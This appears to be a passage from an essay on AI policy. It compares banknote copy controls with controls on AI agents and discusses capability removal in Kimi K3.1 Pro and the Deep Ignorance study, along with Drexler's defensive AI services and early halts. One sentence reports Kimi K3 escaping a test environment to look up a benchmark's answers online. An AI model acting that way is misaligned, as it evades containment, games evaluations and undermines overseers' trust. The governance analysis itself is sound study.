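When color copiers and scanners became cheap, millions of people had equipment that could reproduce banknotes. Governments persuaded manufacturers to make the equipment block the copying of banknotes, rather than monitoring what everyone copied. Many copiers stop when they detect a pattern of five small rings that central banks print on their notes. Adobe's image-editing program, Photoshop, has blocked many banknote images since 2003 with software that a group of central banks developed. A person who tries to copy a note gets an error message, and nobody has to identify them.

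Counterfeiting has stayed rare. The European Central Bank counted 18 counterfeits for every million genuine euro notes in 2024. How much the equipment controls contribute is unclear, because notes also have holograms and watermarks, shops check them, and police pursue the larger producers. In the United States, ordinary inkjet and laser printers accounted for less than 1 percent of the counterfeit money recovered in 1995 and nearly 60 percent by 2014. The controls deter casual copying, but determined people can still print counterfeits.

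The authorities still watched users to some extent. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation showed that some color laser printers mark every page with tiny yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing. Police can use the dots to trace a page after a crime, which is much less intrusive than reading every document in advance.

Central banks design their banknotes, so they can add a mark for machines to recognize. A regulator of AI agents would lack this advantage, because a person who writes an agent program will not add such a mark. An agent and a translation service may also run the same model and perform the same calculations on a chip.

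In 2021 Nvidia released a graphics card that slowed down when it detected the calculations for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks the company accidentally published software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners had programs that bypassed it completely. Mining should be easier to recognize than an agent because it is a narrow, repetitive calculation. Miners also had a strong financial reason to defeat the limit, as would many people who want agents.

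Banknote controls also work because an economy can absorb the few counterfeits that get through, 18 per million notes. A similar failure rate would be good enough for AI agents that run shops, but not for agents that could each cause a catastrophe.

### Removing dangerous abilities before release

An AI developer can also try to make sure that the model people download never learned the dangerous skill. If this worked, the number of people with a copy would matter much less, and nobody would have to monitor them.

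Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company had noticed its models getting better at hacking the longer it trained them, although it had not set out to teach them hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both before releasing the weights and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

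Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and must make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
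| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The new model scored 57 percentage points higher than its predecessor, and the removal reduced that gain by less than 10 points. The reduction may be even smaller for an attacker who can keep trying. The test counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, the released model would solve about 89 percent of tasks in four attempts and 94 percent in five. Some tasks are harder than others, so extra attempts would help less than this, but they take very little effort.

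Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make K3.1 Pro harmless. It says the model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, which amounts to a voluntary adaptation buffer of three months. Because the limit moves with the frontier, it allows more dangerous open models each year as closed ones improve. Other developers can also ignore it, and anyone who wants a model that can hack can download DeepSeek's instead.

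Removal seems to work better for knowledge that few other tasks require. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents, without measurable harm to the models' other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred.

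However, the filtered models could use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding other safeguards, but no combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the missing information. An agent with access to the web could look up much of what its developer had removed. The study's models were also small, and nobody knows whether a much larger one could work out the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

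Hacking ability is harder to remove from an AI model than knowledge of pathogens because it is largely general programming skill. The ability to act as an agent would be even harder to remove. It includes planning long tasks, using tools and recovering from mistakes, and a developer who removed these abilities would have little left to sell to customers of a coding service.

Removing a model's hacking skills may protect better against accidents than against malice. A malicious owner can retrain the model to hack, but a shopkeeper who uses an agent for ordinary work has no reason to. Accidents are a realistic concern, since Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. A model with weaker hacking skills is less likely to escape, though K3 did so with a score of only 33 percent on Moonshot's test.

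### Defense by advanced AI services

Drexler hopes that AI services can protect the world from general agents even if somebody builds one. His report argues that very capable services can exist before such agents do, which would give defenders time to prepare without opposition. He lists four steps:

1. AI systems compete to design attacks and defenses, so that defenders discover the dangerous attacks first.
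2. Governments install the resulting defenses in advance, with far more resources than they expect to need.
3. "Physically-oriented surveillance" continues, to detect what hostile actors could do.
4. Security measures also continue, so that defenders can stop a threat before anyone carries it out.

In the first step, the simulations would give the attackers more skill and the defenders more resources. If the simulated defenders still won easily, the real ones could have some confidence in their design. The plan relies on the defenders having far more computing power, equipment and time than any illegal agent. In this view, a single agent is dangerous only if the rest of the world is much weaker, so a superintelligent agent in a well-prepared world would be one capable system among many.

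This approach covers both misuse and agents acting on their own, because it depends on what an attacker can do, whatever the attacker wants. Drexler's proposal also does not require anyone to work out how to give a general agent good goals, since the defensive systems would be services with bounded tasks.

The evidence that it could work is limited. Drexler mentions that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security. The one he cites, seL4, has a core of roughly 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years. By comparison, the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI to write programs together with proofs that they are correct, which could make this kind of security take much less work. However, a proof covers only the properties somebody thought to specify,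 and it can't stop an employee from giving a password to a persuasive caller.

The plan still includes surveillance, but its purpose would be to collect enough information to put an upper limit on the physical harm that an untrustworthy person or group could do. Defenders might monitor drone factories, machines that make DNA and large stocks of chemicals, but would not need to read what people write on their computers. This is far less intrusive than Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon and would not reveal who belonged to the political opposition.

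It stays that way only while dangerous equipment is large and expensive. If a machine that fits in a garage could make weapons, defenders would have to find out who owned one and what they made with it. The original argument would then apply to machines instead of software, and inspectors would enter homes as costs fell. Drexler notes that crude security measures might require strong interventions or strict limits on what people own, and hopes that better-designed measures could be milder.

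Whoever controls such defenses could also use them for conquest or repression. The 2019 report calls for "impartial, genuinely defensive" services, but doesn't say who would run them or under what law. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* pairs such defenses with structured transparency, so that rival states could confirm a system was defensive without seeing each other's secrets. It also suggests that analysts prepare such plans now, before their governments are interested, so that the plans are ready in a crisis.

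### When a society could not recover

Resilience helps only with failures that a society can survive, so attacks that could end civilization still have to be prevented. In the earlier example, builders whom no penalty deters make five attempts a year. If society could recover from one successful attack each year, police would have to stop 80 percent of attempts. If a single success might end civilization, even one a century would be too many, and police would have to stop at least 99.8 percent.

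Police can rely on other defenses to help meet this standard. If police stop 90 percent of attempts with tips, undercover work and court-approved searches, those defenses have to defeat 98 percent of the rest. In theory, a society could therefore meet the standard without mass monitoring. But its defenses would have to be extraordinarily good and work the first time against a kind of attack nobody had seen before.

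Supporters of resilience can reply that surveillance also fails permanently if it misses one dangerous builder, and that defenses at least offer a second chance to stop the attack. This is a good reason to build defenses in any case, but it does not show that they would be enough, particularly against an agent that studied them and waited until it was ready.

The strength of the objection depends on the type of harm. Cyberattacks have so far been recoverable, and most physical attacks destroy a limited area. An engineered pandemic or an agent that permanently escaped human control might not be recoverable. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help with these potentially unrecoverable harms, which are what people who want to ban general agents mostly worry about.

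### Acting while there are few builders

If prevention is necessary, it is easiest before many people can build the dangerous system. At that stage, a ban can work even if inspectors miss some attempts, and they can watch data centers instead of homes. This is the reasoning behind the draft superintelligence agreement. An early halt also leaves governments more options, because they can lift a ban later but cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. AISI describes the hacking abilities of open models as a "persistent and irreversible" risk, according to The Decoder.

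Toner opposes lasting controls on fixed capabilities but accepts part of this case. She exempts policies aimed at the frontier from her criticism and thinks features built into chips might eventually help the United States and China verify an agreement.

Suppose a closed model demonstrates for the first time that it could cause a catastrophe. If open models keep trailing closed ones by six to seven months, anyone with enough chips will be able to run something similar about half a year later. Under the draft agreement, just finding the smallest clusters it covers would take two years. A halt that depends on tracking chips would therefore have to start well before the demonstration, without the most persuasive evidence for it. A government that waited for proof could still forbid the release of new weights, but it would have only those few months to get every leading country to agree.

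A halt can also lose its initial advantage as the forbidden agent gets cheaper to build. Suppose governments stop large training runs for three years, but chips and methods keep improving at the earlier illustrative rates. The agent would then cost 1/74 as much to build, and if budgets follow the simplest power law, 74 times as many people could afford it. If restrictions on research cut the yearly gain from better methods from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the number of people who could afford it would grow about ninefold instead. Governments would still have more builders to control at the end than at the beginning, unless they had also slowed progress in chips.

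Much therefore depends on how people use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments relying on restrictions will neglect their defenses. Toner has found that many people who argue for restricting access really want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare, and she considers this close to her own position. In that case, a short halt is nearly the same policy as a longer adaptation buffer.

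The two approaches conflict over agents that might escape control. Drexler's defenses require AI services at least as capable as the agents they would have to stop, and the draft agreement would prevent anyone from training such services. A ban on agents alone would allow the services, but people could also use them to build banned agents, so the defenses would have to be in place before the services became widely available.
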